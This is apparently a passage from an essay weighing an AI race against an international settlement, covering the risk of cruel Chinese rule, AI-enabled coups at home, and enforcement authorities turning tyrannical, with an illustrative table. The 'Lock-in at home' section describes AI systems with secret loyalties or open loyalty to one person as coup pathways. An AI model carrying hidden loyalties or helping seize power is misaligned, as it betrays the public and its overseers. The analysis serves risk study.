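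*The totalitarian threat* (Caplan, 2008) argues that twentieth-century totalitarian governments needed only a small fraction of their brutality to keep power, and used most of it to turn ordinary people into willing servants. This weakens some writers' hope that a completely secure ruler would have little reason to be cruel. A ruler who could design obedient subjects would also have less need to brutalize people into serving willingly. The cruelty most likely to remain is the kind a ruler wants for its own sake, such as punishing enemies.

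Disagreement about China is therefore largely about how likely this last kind of cruelty is. Suppose a regime that tortured on a vast scale would cause 1,000 times as much suffering as one that was merely repressive. If there is a 1% chance that a permanent Chinese regime would torture on that scale, that chance accounts for about 91% of the expected suffering under it. Lowering the estimate to 0.1% cuts the expected suffering by more than 80%. Nobody has evidence precise enough to choose between these two probabilities.

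China's record under Mao shows that the probability of cruelty after a Chinese victory is not zero, but Deng's reforms show how much a regime can change within a few years. A lock-in would fix the values of whoever was in charge when it happened, so the character of China's leaders at that time would matter more than the average character of its leaders over the past century. An American race for dominance could make a Chinese victory less likely, but if it made Chinese politics more militant, it could also make cruelty after such a victory more likely.

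Suffering-focused people who fear this small chance of extreme cruelty have to ask the same question about their own side.

### Lock-in at home

Katzke and Futerman warn that a country could win the race and then lose its own democracy in a coup. One commenter on the fanaticism study expects that, by default, the chief executive or board of an AI company would control superintelligence, and the United States would no longer be a liberal democracy, though the government might notice in time and take some control. Althaus and colleagues consider AI-enabled coups an especially serious risk in the United States because a few companies there have the most advanced systems.

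*Here Are The Pathways*, an essay on LessWrong, lists four ways such a coup could lead to totalitarian rule: AI systems with secret loyalties, AI systems openly loyal to one person, better surveillance, and AI that faithfully serves bad values. It also acknowledges that the threat was formulated recently and has received little empirical study. The absence of past AI coups is weak evidence that they are unlikely, since no earlier AI could have carried one out.

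People who seize power are also more likely than most to be cruel. According to Althaus and colleagues, most fanatics who have ruled countries gained power through violent coups or revolutions. A democratic country's good record under elected governments is therefore weak evidence of how someone who overthrew its government would behave.

To reduce this danger, Forethought researchers recommend that companies audit AI for secret loyalties, train it to refuse to help with coups, publish the principles it follows and give more people access to its capabilities. A race makes some of these precautions harder, because the secrecy that protects a project from foreign spies also shields it from domestic scrutiny.

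Even a democracy that survived could lock in serious moral mistakes. MacAskill suggests that the values of the American founders might last for an extremely long time if the United States built them into AGI-enforced institutions. Those institutions might protect freedom of speech and religion, but if they also fixed today's views about animals or digital minds, they could allow suffering that later generations would have wanted to stop. 80,000 Hours warns that a state could deny rights to AI systems that deserved them and exploit those systems for national goals.

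### Lock-in by an enforcement authority

A settlement can itself create a permanent ruler, as Caplan warned about world government. Matthew Barnett, an AI researcher, has objected that an authority strong enough to police a long pause in AI development could become a tyranny. 80,000 Hours likewise warns that totalitarians could capture institutions set up to stop people from misusing dangerous technology.

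The danger grows with the length of the pause. If training efficiency kept improving at the threefold yearly rate mentioned earlier, a training run that costs $1 billion now would cost about $17,000 in ten years. Inspectors could police a short pause by watching large data centres and chip factories. To police a pause of several decades, they might have to monitor millions of ordinary computers, unless governments also restricted research or chip sales.

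A joint laboratory or a treaty between two powers need not create such an authority. Each country could keep its own army and police. They could limit the inspectors to a few kinds of industrial site and have the inspectors' powers expire unless both governments renewed them. These limits would make tyranny less likely but cheating easier, and cheating could also lead to lock-in.

An example with invented figures shows how lock-in from these different sources changes the choice. Suppose a state has a 90% chance of winning a race, a settlement has a 20% risk of breaking down, and the rival's permanent rule would have a 10% chance of being cruel on a vast scale. The table shows the average share of the world that would end up under such cruelty, leaving out loss of control.

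| Assumptions | Racing | Settlement |
|---|---|---|
| Own side is never cruel; settlement prevents cruelty while it holds | 1.0% | 2.0% |
| Own side has a 2% chance of being cruel; settlement prevents cruelty while it holds | 2.8% | 2.0% |
| Own side has a 2% chance of being cruel; each side rules half the world as it likes | 2.8% | 6.8% |
| Own side has a 2% chance of being cruel; the authority that prevents cruelty has a 2% chance of becoming a cruel world government | 2.8% | 3.6% |

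Racing looks safer in the first row because the calculation leaves out the possibility of tyranny at home. With an effective ban on cruelty, as in the first two rows, racing is safer only if the rival is more than nine times as likely as one's own side to be cruel. If each side can do as it likes in its own half, racing is safer whenever the rival is even slightly more likely to be cruel. A settlement with an enforcement authority is safer than racing only if the authority has a less than 1% chance of becoming a cruel world government.

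These results also depend on the state having a large lead. If it had only an even chance of winning, racing would score 5% in the first row and 6% in the others, and settlement would be safer in every row except the third. The rival would be just as cruel, but racing would be much more likely to put it in charge.
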